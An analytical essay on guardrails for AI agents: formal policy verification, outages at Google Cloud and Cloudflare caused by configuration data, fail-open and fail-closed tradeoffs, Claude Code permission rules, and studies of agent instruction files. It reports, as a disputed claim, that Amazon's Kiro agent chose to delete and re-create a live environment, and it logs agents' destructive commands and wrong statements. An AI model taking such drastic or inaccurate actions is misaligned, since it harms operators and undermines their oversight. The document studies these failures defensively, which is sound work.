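A solver can prove only the property somebody gives it. A proof of the shop's 100-dollar refund limit, for example, wouldn't rule out repeated smaller refunds on one order. AWS's designers know that few customers can state their requirements formally, so AWS offers a service called IAM Access Analyzer. According to SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, the service reverses the usual process by working out what a policy grants and letting customers identify which of those grants they intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains how its engine condenses a policy into a few statements about who has access. Customers don't have to write logic, but somebody still has to read the statements and recognise the wrong one. The statements also won't include a requirement that nobody put into the policy, such as a limit on total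 refunds per order.

The guarantees also depend on the schema. According to Cedar's documentation, the analysis covers the requests and data that conform to the schema. If the schema misdescribes the refund tool, the proof remains valid but may not protect the shop's money. Vatsa and colleagues address this by having a reviewer approve each schema declaration separately before anyone writes a policy.

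A refund request can fit an accurate schema and still contain false data. The solver considers every reason a request could contain, so a proof about amounts and reasons holds whichever reason is given. But neither the solver nor the engine can check whether the goods were damaged. If the agent fills in the reason, a customer who persuades it to write "damaged" gets the higher limit. The shop would do better to take the reason from the warehouse's record of returned goods.

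Fisler and colleagues had a similar problem with roles. Their university policy was safe only if no faculty member was also a student, so they gave Margrave that assumption. They say the organisation must check such assumptions separately. The surrounding software should produce only permitted combinations of roles, and managers have to decide which roles may overlap.

Torlak's theorems also depend on the solver's answers being correct, and nobody has verified the solver the way Torlak verified the translation. Zelkova runs several solvers at once for speed, and it takes the first answer without comparing it with the others. A solver error still seems a much smaller risk than a misunderstood requirement, because these solvers are widely used and a counterexample is easy to check by running it through the engine.

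A proof about a policy covers only actions that reach the policy engine, so it doesn't cover a payment tool that bypasses the engine. SoS-VO's *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* warns against analysing policies in isolation from the systems they belong to. Fisler and colleagues argue that putting policies in separate files at least makes the rest of the program easier to analyse. Someone would still have to list every tool and credential an agent holds and confirm that each use goes through the engine.

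## Outages caused by policy and configuration data at Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Even when every request goes through a policy engine, a bad policy file can stop the engine from working. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had five incidents between them involving policy or configuration data. In the first three, a program crashed or returned errors because it wasn't written to handle the data it received. In the last two, the programs ran as written but did far more than the engineers intended.

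| Date | Change | Effect | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | A quota policy with blank fields enters Google's database | The policy checker crashes in every region | 40 minutes to disable the faulty check, up to 2 h 40 min to recover in one region |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare changes permissions in a database | A generated file exceeds a limit and websites return errors | 3 hours for most traffic, over 5½ in all |
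| 5 December 2025 | Cloudflare turns off an internal test tool | Websites on an older system return errors | 25 minutes |
| 22 January 2026 | Cloudflare deletes a condition from a routing policy | One router attracts other networks' traffic | 25 minutes |
| 20 February 2026 | Cloudflare automates the removal of address ranges | The program removes ranges still in use | About 5 hours |

### Google Cloud: blank fields in a quota policy

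Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full, traces the June outage to a program called Service Control. The program checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage limit (quota). Each region runs its own copy of the program, which reads policies from a database in that region. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies policy changes to all regions almost instantly.

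On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. No region had trouble, because the code ran only when a policy used the new check, and no policy did yet. The staged rollout therefore never tested the part that later failed. The code also had no proper error handling and no *feature flag*, a switch that would have let Google turn on the check gradually, starting with its own internal projects.

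At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when its new code tried to use a value that didn't exist, and crashed again each time it restarted and read the same policy. The crashes stopped all the checks, whereas a missing value in a policy language can make it skip a single prohibition.

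Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had shipped the new check with a "red button" to disable it. The button was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40, and recovery began in the smaller regions. In one large region, us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. Programs usually avoid this by waiting a random, increasing time before each retry, but Service Control didn't. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send some load to other databases, so that region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

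Google's public status page depended on the same infrastructure, and the first notice to customers appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it during the outage. An organisation whose guardrail alerts depend on the policy engine could similarly receive no warning when the engine fails.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025: a file over its limit

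Cloudflare's Bot Management scores every request on whether a person or a program probably sent it, and customers use these scores to block bots. The machine-learning model that computes the scores needs a list of *features*, the traits it examines. A database query generated a new list every five minutes for all of Cloudflare's machines.

Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how a sensible permission change broke this list. Users of the database already had access to some underlying tables, and the change let them see the descriptions of those tables too. The query that built the list looked roughly like this:

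```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
```

The query doesn't specify which database to search. Until that day it had access to the table's columns in only one database, so it didn't need to. After the change it also returned the columns from a second database, which filled the list with duplicates. Whoever wrote the query had relied, perhaps without realising it, on a missing permission to filter the results. A condition such as `database = 'default'` would have prevented the duplicates.

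To save time, the proxy (the program that handles customers' traffic) reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. It normally uses about 60. The bad file contained more than 200, so it must have grown by more than the doubling in size that Prince describes.

Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy. The newer one crashed, and visitors got error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Because zero meant a likely bot, customers who blocked likely bots also blocked ordinary visitors. If an agent's guardrail used a risk score where zero meant harmless, the same fault would let everything through.

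Engineers took a long time to find the cause. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so each five-minute run produced a good or a bad feature file depending on which part of the database the query ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, and engineers had traced them to the feature file by 13:37. They stopped sending out new files at 14:24 and deployed an older one worldwide at 14:30. The remaining services were back by 17:06. Rolling out the permission change gradually gave little protection because the file it affected still went to every machine at once.

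### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025: a kill switch

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects the beginning of each incoming request, and engineers began gradually rolling out an increase in the amount it inspects, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off with a second change. According to Cloudflare (2025), the second change went through a global configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

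To turn off the tool, they used a *kill switch*, which disables a misbehaving firewall rule. Engineers had used it in several earlier incidents and followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. After evaluating the rules, the older proxy ran code like this (shortened):

```
if rule_result.action == "execute" then
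  rule_result.execute.results = ...
end
```

The kill switch had correctly skipped the rule, so the object `rule_result.execute` didn't exist. The second line failed, and the visitor got an error page. The first line needed one more test:

```
if rule_result.action == "execute" and rule_result.execute then
```

The outage affected customers who were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to its incident report, while its repair plan two weeks later refers to 28% of the applications behind its network. Cloudflare doesn't explain why these two different measures have the same value. Automated alerts led to an incident call within three minutes, and the outage lasted 25 minutes.

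The faulty line had been in the code for years. Cloudflare points out that a language with strict types would have prevented the error, and that its newer proxy, written in Rust, handled the change without trouble. Yet Rust code crashed in November because a programmer had used `unwrap`, which stops the program if an operation fails.

After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised more kill switches. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) includes the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Such switches are worth having, since Google's red button ended its outage, but using one is itself a configuration change. A company with an emergency stop for its agents should therefore test it beforehand on every kind of rule and tool call it might have to stop.

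### January 2026: deleting a condition widened a rule

Networks on the internet announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. A router's export policy determines which of its known routes it may announce to outside networks. Cloudflare's router in Miami had been announcing addresses belonging to the company's Bogotá data centre. Upgrades had made these announcements unnecessary, so on 22 January engineers used an automated tool to remove them.

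Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, print the change and the policy it produced. In simplified form, one of the rules changed like this:

```
 from {
-    prefix-list 6-BOG04-SITE-LOCAL;
     route-type internal;
 }
 then accept;
```

The minus sign marks the deleted line. Before the change, the rule accepted only routes that were both Bogotá routes and internal, or B ∩ I, where B is the set of Bogotá routes and I the set of internal routes. Deleting the line removed the Bogotá condition, so the rule accepted all of I. The engineers wanted it to accept nothing, which would have required deleting the whole rule.

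The same slip is easy to make with agent permissions. Suppose the online shop has a permit for refunds of up to 100 dollars on orders from its Lisbon branch:

```
when { resource.branch == "Lisbon" && context.amount <= 100 }
```

After the branch closes, a developer tidies up by deleting the part about Lisbon. The agent can then give refunds of up to 100 dollars on orders from every branch.

On these routers, "internal" includes routes that Cloudflare has learned from other networks and passed around inside its own. The Miami router therefore offered to carry traffic for networks such as Meta's. Some of that traffic congested the link between Miami and Atlanta, and Cloudflare's firewall filters discarded up to 12 gigabits of it per second. The change affected only one router and only IPv6, the newer type of internet address. After 25 minutes an engineer reversed the change by hand and paused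 the automation.

Herdes and Strickx concede that the change "looks innocent at a glance", since a reviewer sees only lines being removed. Cloudflare plans to check automatically for empty or erroneous rules, though checking only for empty rules would have missed this case because one condition remained. It is also adding explicit rules that block routes from peers and providers from being passed on, which would have overridden the mistaken permission. A comparison of the old and new policies, like the one AWS offers for Cedar, would have shown that the new policy was more permissive, which should have stopped anyone who meant to remove announcements.

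### February 2026: an empty value meant "all"

Some Cloudflare customers own ranges of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, an employee had to do it by hand. After the two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare set out to replace risky manual steps like this, and engineers wrote a task to regularly fetch the prefixes waiting for deletion and delete them.

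Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, show the request the task sent:

```
GET /v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The server that received it worked roughly like this:

```
if pending_delete != "" {
    return the prefixes waiting for deletion
}
return all prefixes
```

The request included `pending_delete` but gave it no value, so the server read an empty string. This made the condition false, and the server returned every customer's prefixes. The task treated all of them as waiting for deletion. With `?pending_delete=true`, it would have received the right list.

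The task started deleting at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, and the services behind them were unreachable. The rest were unaffected only because the task worked through the list gradually. Customers could restore many of the prefixes themselves. About 300 had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers did not finish rebuilding those settings until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the outage's total length at 6 hours 7 minutes, though their timeline covers just over five hours.

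Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take, but not the task running by itself, and the test data was too unlike the real data. Cloudflare now wants the server to accept only a true-or-false value, and it is building a circuit breaker that halts unusually large or fast deletions. Both ideas can be applied to agents. If an agent has a tool that deletes all records matching a filter, a blank filter may match everything. A policy can block deletions without a filter, and the tool can limit how many records a single call may delete.

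### Releasing configuration in stages

Before these outages, Cloudflare released software far more cautiously than configuration. New software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, describes this speed as useful against new attacks but rarely needed. The plan's main measure was to release configuration in the same way as software.

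Cloudflare calls its method *health-mediated deployment*. Each team chooses measurements that indicate whether its service is working and sets limits for them. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) gives the example of a service that must return internal errors for fewer than 0.1% of requests. If the error rate rises where the new version is running, the system automatically restores the old one. Engineers check whether the limits are tight enough by replaying measurements from past incidents to see how quickly the system would have reacted.

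In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had extended gradual release to configuration with a tool called Snapstone. A team packages a change, such as a data file like November's or a control flag like December's, and Snapstone releases it in steps. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That seems right, because the file caused many errors as soon as a machine loaded it. Google also promised to release its globally copied data in steps.

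Releasing configuration in stages can miss faults that take effect later. Microsoft was already releasing configuration this way for Azure Front Door, a service much like Cloudflare's, when the service had two outages in October 2025. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that on 29 October a bad configuration passed the health checks at every stage because the crash came later, when servers cleaned up old data in the background. By then the system had saved the bad configuration as its "last known good" copy. In the 9 October outage, the safeguards had blocked a bad configuration, but engineers bypassed them during a manual cleanup.

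Microsoft has since made servers finish all processing of a new configuration before they report success. It also designed a separate process for each server, the "Food Taster", which loads every configuration first and handles no customer traffic, so a crash there does not affect customers. With the extra stages, a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach all servers, up from five to ten. Microsoft later reported that these repairs were complete and in use across the platform.

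Health checks of this kind have a bigger gap for permissions, because they mainly detect requests that fail, and a rule that permits too much makes fewer requests fail. Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, one in 500 of them above the limit, and a new policy accidentally omits the limit. If the first stage of the release applies the new policy to 5% of requests for one hour, it will cover about four requests. The chance that any of them is above the limit is less than 1%, and if one were, the refund would go through and count as a success. The shop would learn more by running last month's 60,000 logged requests through the old and new policies before the release. About 120 of them would change from "deny" to "allow".

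### Coding rules enforced by AI review

Cloudflare also collected its engineering standards in what it calls the Codex. Specialists propose a standard, colleagues discuss it, and an AI agent extracts short rules from the approved text. One rule forbids `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts. Another requires services to confirm that their dependencies are in the expected state before processing anything. Cloudflare argues that these rules would have stopped the code behind the November and December outages before anyone merged it.

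An AI reviewer checks each proposed code change against the rules. Cloudflare introduces these rules in two steps, according to Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*. Once a standard is approved, the reviewer only comments on violations. When Cloudflare later marks the standard as enforced, violations of its mandatory rules can block the change. Over a few months in 2026, the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them (7%).

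Reimann doesn't report how many of these warnings were correct or how many violations the reviewer missed, and the Puppet linter showed how much those error rates matter. The claim about the two outages is also easier to believe for November than for December, since a simple text search can find `unwrap`. The December fault was in old code, and the reviews Reimann describes begin when somebody proposes a change, so code that nobody edits may never be reviewed. For rules that a program can check mechanically, Cloudflare has started to supply linters, which run in milliseconds, while the AI reviewer takes a couple of minutes. It makes sense to keep the model for rules that require judgement.

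It is too early to tell whether the whole programme has worked. In late October 2026, the list of outage reports on Cloudflare's blog included none after 20 February that the company had caused. That is a good sign, but the list leaves out the January route leak, so it may be missing other incidents.

### Open, closed or stale

In June a broken check in Service Control stopped everyone, and Google promised to rebuild the system so that it fails open when a check breaks. For quotas this is sensible, because nearly all customers are within their quota at any given time. An hour without the check serves almost everybody correctly, and Google can deal afterwards with the few who used too much. But Service Control also checks whether requests are authorised, and Google didn't distinguish between the two kinds of check in its promise. If an authorisation check fails open, strangers can read private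 data, and nobody can undo that.

We can put this as a rough calculation. Let h be the share of requests that a working check would refuse, a the loss from letting one of them through, and r the loss from refusing a legitimate request. Failing open is cheaper if

h × a < (1 − h) × r

If an improper refund costs the shop $900 on average and delaying a proper one costs $5 in staff time, failing open is cheaper only when fewer than about one request in 180 is improper. That might be true on an ordinary day, but the share of improper requests rises when people can profit from the failure. A customer who discovers that the limit disappears whenever the engine is down will ask for large refunds then, or look for a way to bring the engine down. Safety rules exist largely because of such people, so the share of improper requests on a normal day is a poor guide to the cost of failing open.

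Failing closed also has drawbacks. During the November outage, logins failed for most people who tried to use Cloudflare Access, which controls access to companies' internal applications. None of them reached an application, so the protection held, but authorised employees were locked out too. In both late-2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since built backup ways of getting authorisation for 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 people. Attackers may look for these backups, because each is another way around the normal controls.

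People who are locked out tend to improvise. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency changes and whether these had quietly become permanent. Drift starts this way, and a guardrail that often blocks legitimate work makes it more likely.

Operators sometimes change the failure mode during an incident. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses ending in .de, published faulty digital signatures. Address-lookup services that verify these signatures rejected the answers, as they should, and many .de sites were hard to reach for about three hours. Cloudflare's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* describes how the company's lookup service reduced the effect by serving older, stored answers. Its engineers then applied an exception that treats .de as unsigned. This makes sites reachable again, but while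 the exception lasts, the service can't use signatures to detect forged answers for .de addresses.

The stored answers are an example of failing stale, which is now Cloudflare's first choice when a server can't read a new configuration file. Only if there is no earlier good file does the server fail open or closed, depending on which Cloudflare's engineers judged less harmful for that product. Bot Management fails open, since letting in some bots for a while is better than blocking every visitor. For the shop's refund limit, the three options would work like this when a new policy file is unreadable:

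| Mode | Refund of 40 dollars | Refund of 250 dollars | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Allowed | Allowed | The limit is gone until somebody notices |
| Fail closed | Refused | Refused | Customers wait, and staff may switch the guardrail off |
| Fail stale | Allowed | Refused | A new prohibition doesn't take effect |

Failing stale is usually the best of these options. It would have prevented the November outage, and probably Google's too if Service Control had kept a usable copy of the old policies. It is dangerous when the new file contains an urgent prohibition, such as a block on a hijacked agent. Operators therefore need an alarm when an engine rejects a file, and a separate way to stop an agent, such as withdrawing its credentials. An old copy also doesn't help if the new file is readable but wrong, as in January, or if the fault is in the request rather than the policy.

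A guardrail for agents can also refer a call to a person. When the engine fails and no good policy is available, the shop could let the agent keep reading orders so it can still answer customers, and queue every refund for staff. This might delay a 40-dollar refund by an hour, but a mistaken payment is hard to recover.

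## Instruction files and permission settings of coding agents

Coding agents already refer some tool calls to a person. Many open-source projects publish their agents' configuration, so researchers can count the faults in it. Advisory instructions, such as how to build the project, are in a file usually called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Enforced permission rules are in a separate settings file. Researchers have studied the instruction files more closely, although the settings files determine what an agent can do.

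### How Claude Code combines permission rules

Suppose the online shop's developers use Claude Code to work on the shop's website. They commit this file, `.claude/settings.json`, to their repository:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(.env)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. The agent may run tests and use Git freely, but it needs approval to publish changes with `git push`. It may not open `.env`, a file that often contains passwords.

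The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule doesn't take precedence. If `git push origin main` matches both an ask rule and an allow rule, the harness prompts the user for approval, even if the allow rule is more specific. Similarly, a team that denies `aws *` can't use an allow rule to make an exception for `aws s3 ls`.

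Docker's agents use the same three lists but check them in the order deny, allow, ask. With that order, the allow rule for Git would match first, and the agent would push without asking for confirmation. If the shop moved its rules to Docker's format and translated only the syntax, it would lose the confirmation step and get no error message.

Claude Code combines rules from several sources:

| Source | Who it affects | Normally in the repository? |
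|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | Everyone in the organisation | No |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | One developer, in one project | No |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Everyone who works on the project | Yes |
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | One developer, in all projects | No |

If two files give different values for an ordinary setting, such as which model to use, Claude Code takes the value from the source higher in the table. But it merges the permission lists from all the files. An allow rule in any file therefore lets a matching call run without Claude Code asking the user, unless the call also matches an ask or deny rule in any file.

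The team therefore can't withdraw a permission just by deleting it from the shared file, because a developer's own file may still grant it. Adding a deny rule works, since a deny from any source overrides an allow from any other. An organisation can also make the managed settings the only source of permission rules. Soldani points out that managed policy is the only layer a user can't unset.

Some rules look right but don't do what their author meant. Claude Code checks file changes against `Edit` rules, so a deny rule written as `Write(docs/**)` doesn't protect that folder. In a developer's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` covers a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the project's secrets. A rule about a tool's parameter doesn't match a call that omits the parameter, the same gap that let the 900-dollar refund through. Anthropic warns that a deny rule on a command "isn't a security boundary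 around the program" and recommends operating-system sandboxing where the limit has to hold.

According to Anthropic's settings page, Claude Code skips a malformed rule in a project or personal settings file and applies the rest. It shows a warning dialog at the start of an interactive session, but not in an unattended run. If the skipped rule was a deny rule, its prohibition no longer applies, much as Cedar drops a forbid rule that raises an error.

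### Approvals saved outside version control

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` and applies it to all later sessions in that repository. It also adds the file to the developer's Git ignore list, which keeps it out of commits. This keeps one person's choices from applying to the whole team, but no colleague reviews the new rule and the project's history doesn't record it.

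If one of the shop's developers gives standing approval for `npm run deploy` while publishing an urgent fix, the committed file doesn't change, but the agent on her machine can now deploy the website without asking. This is drift, caused by normal use of the harness. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it came from, but somebody has to run it on each developer's machine.

Anthropic partly limits the risk. The harness offers to save a rule only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. For a command with several parts, the harness saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. Allow rules that come with a repository take effect only after the developer accepts a dialog listing them. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only add restrictions. However, allow rules in an untracked local file normally take effect without the dialog.

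### Broad permissions in public repositories

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of over-broad permissions. The scan covered 2,660 public repositories with at least two kinds of agent configuration, such as settings and skills. A *skill* is a set of instructions for one kind of task that the agent loads only when needed.

| Finding | Share of all repositories | Share of those with the relevant component |
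|---|---|---|
| An outside tool package without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 24.5% |
| A skill that approves a broad class of commands in advance | 101 (3.8%) | 5.1% |
| Settings that allow a broad class of commands | 67 (2.5%) | 12.6% |
| Any of the three | 409 (15.4%) | |

A typical broad grant is `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python program to run. Such a program can do almost anything the developer's account can do, unless a sandbox confines it. If a configuration file omits version numbers, it may later start different software from what somebody reviewed, even though the file has not changed.

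These findings are smells in the sense used for Puppet scripts, because a broad grant may be deliberate and harmless inside a sealed container. Kapner and colleagues did not observe any agents running, and their search favoured projects that advertise their agent tools. Saved approvals normally stay out of Git, so a scan of public repositories misses most of them. The share of developers' agents with broad permissions may therefore be higher than 2.5%.

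The scanner wrongly classed every general permission for the search command `find` as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. Even with that permission, Claude Code asks before it uses `find` to start another program. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. A second program, written to check the scanner, missed the error because the same team wrote both programs with the same misunderstanding.

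Few projects seem to write permissions down. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports declared permission limits in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, but in a third of the files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code. The search program was fragile and may have missed some limits. About 10% of the configuration files were exact copies of files in other repositories, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. A careless permission grant in a popular template could also spread through copying.

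### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region. The *Financial Times* blamed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* says the outage reportedly lasted about 13 hours and was in mainland China.

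Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames a "misconfigured role", meaning an incorrect set of permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do.

According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon has never published its internal report, so outsiders can't check what Kiro did or what the role allowed. Amazon's own explanation is still enough to classify this as a permissions failure. A role that can delete a live environment is dangerous whether a person or an agent uses it, and an agent may choose a drastic repair that an experienced engineer would reject. We can't tell from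 one disputed case how common such failures are.

### Six smells in instruction files

In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) used 14 online articles of advice to compile a catalogue of smells for instruction files. They then looked for six smells in 100 files from popular open-source projects. They used a simple threshold for two of them. For the other four, they gave a small Google model each file with a description of the smell, and one researcher reviewed what the model flagged.

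| Smell | Meaning | How they detected it | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats style rules that a linter already checks | Model | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file is too long | 200 lines or more | 42 | – |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks load in every session | Model | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | Model | 28 | 16 |
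| Init fossilization | Nobody has revised an automatically generated file | Only one commit | 24 | – |
| Blind reference | The file mentions a document without explaining its purpose | Model | 16 | 14 |

The review rejected 24 of the study's 207 flagged instances, which leaves 183. Contradictions were the hardest to detect, with a precision of 57%. One real file contained an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, another to put them in `packages/components`. The researchers did not measure how many smells the model missed.

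The test for init fossilization is also crude, since a developer may have written a good file by hand and never needed to change it. However, all 24 projects remained active after creating the file, and two made more than 1,500 further commits. In the wider collection of *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, 58% of the files had only one commit.

About 13 of the 16 files with a confirmed contradiction were also over the length limit, much as Wool found more errors in more complex firewall rule sets. None of the six smells concerns security. The researchers excluded the problem of passwords and keys stored in instruction files because it isn't specific to coding agents. Their catalogue lists what practitioners advise against, and the study did not test whether the smells make agents behave worse.

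### Testing length and contradictions

Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, partly because agents follow longer files less well. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this and similar advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked all 16,050 functions the agent wrote. Without the instruction, the agent never added the comment.

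| Condition | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File of 25 lines | 60.0% |
| File of 100 lines | 65.2% |
| File of 250 lines | 67.7% |
| File of 500 lines | 64.0% |
| No contradiction | 63.7% |
| A second file forbids such comments | 64.1% |

Neither length nor contradiction had a detectable effect. The data were about ten times more likely if length had no effect than under the alternative McMillan compared it with, and the corresponding ratio for contradiction was about 19. Moving the instruction within the file or adding more files also had no detectable effect, but the data can't rule out effects of up to about six percentage points for these two changes.

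The task mattered much more, as the agent added the comment to 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard but to 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%, so ten functions multiplied the odds by about 0.56 (0.944¹⁰). An agent that started at 70% compliance would then be at about 57%. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied between tasks, so it needs a separate test.

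The experiment weakens the case for treating a 250-line file as a fault, but it used one trivial instruction and mostly one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It did not test files far beyond 500 lines, such as the 1,477-line one that dos Santos and colleagues found. Conflicts may also matter more when obeying a rule makes the task harder. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a file in which two rules clashed on the assigned tasks. Three agents followed the task and one followed the rule.

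Overall, the agent did not follow a simple, harmless instruction in about a third of the functions, which is the most important result for permissions. Newer models may do better, but an instruction file alone is not enough for a limit that has to hold every time.

### Turning instructions into enforced rules

Only some instructions can become permission rules. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, divided the instruction files of 64 popular projects into 2,116 statements. AI agents did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. About 64% of the statements were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action. The others described the project. The researchers then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a program would have to examine in order to enforce them:

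| What the program must examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it can observe | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events or the movement of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

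Permission rules like Claude Code's mainly suit the third group. The fourth group requires a record of earlier events, just as a limit on the shop's total refunds per order would.

Many policies also leave out information a program needs to enforce them. "Never modify upstream source code" is clear to a developer, but a program can enforce it only if given the folders that contain that code. Only about 300 policies named every command, path or pattern they depended on. The published percentages imply that roughly 220 of these concerned file contents and about ten concerned sequences of events. That leaves some 70 policies, or 5% of the total, that a team could turn directly into a rule about a single action. This estimate is rough, and the share would rise if someone first looked up the missing folders and commands.

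In Zheng and colleagues' system, the agent reads the project and writes the formal rule, and the operating system enforces it, including on programs that the agent's commands start. The agent can add restrictions but can't loosen those set before it started. If the agent misreads an instruction, though, the operating system will enforce the wrong rule.

### Six weeks of failures in one repository

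Instruction files tend to grow because people respond to mistakes by adding rules. Chakrabarti studied 1,867 repositories and found that these files grow by 226% on average over their lifetime and that people are less likely to delete older instructions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites this result and follows the process in detail in a single repository.

The repository contained Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's job applications, language study and personal deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited it daily under shared rules. When an agent made a mistake that might happen again, the owner's policy was to add a written rule or a program that checks for it. The study covers 4 September to 15 October 2026 and lists 118 failures, three of which fall outside those dates.

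| Failure | Total | Happened again after the fix | Did not | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent software or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronisation problem | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
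| Other | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **118** | **39** | **8** | **71** |

The 39 recurrences and eight non-recurrences don't give a failure rate for the fixes. A single repetition counted as a recurrence, but a fix counted as successful only after at least seven days without a repetition. Many fixes were made too late in the study to be followed for seven days.

Drift, which includes stale documentation that describes the project as it used to be, was the largest category, with 48 cases. But 35 of them came from one day, 14 October, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had AI models audit the whole repository. Without that day, drift accounts for 13 of 83 failures. Still, it kept returning. After a new check stopped one form of drift, another appeared within one to nine days.

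The main instruction file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then set a size limit, and the file shrank to 1,435 words by the end of the study, but much of the text moved into skills and other rule files. The total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366, fell to 11,877 after a manual clean-up, then rose again to 15,122 by the end. A limit on one file may therefore remove the "context bloat" smell without reducing the number of rules people have to maintain.

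Some fixes caused new problems. A guard program that blocks dangerous commands also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one, and its search pattern missed some forms of a command it was meant to block. A timer that kept copies of the repository synchronised interfered with agents while they were working. However, in 74 recorded sessions, the guard blocked 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the shared Git history.

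### What an AI audit finds

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the repository's monthly AI audit on 47 known stale statements and 20 planted errors. Three models each ran the audit three times.

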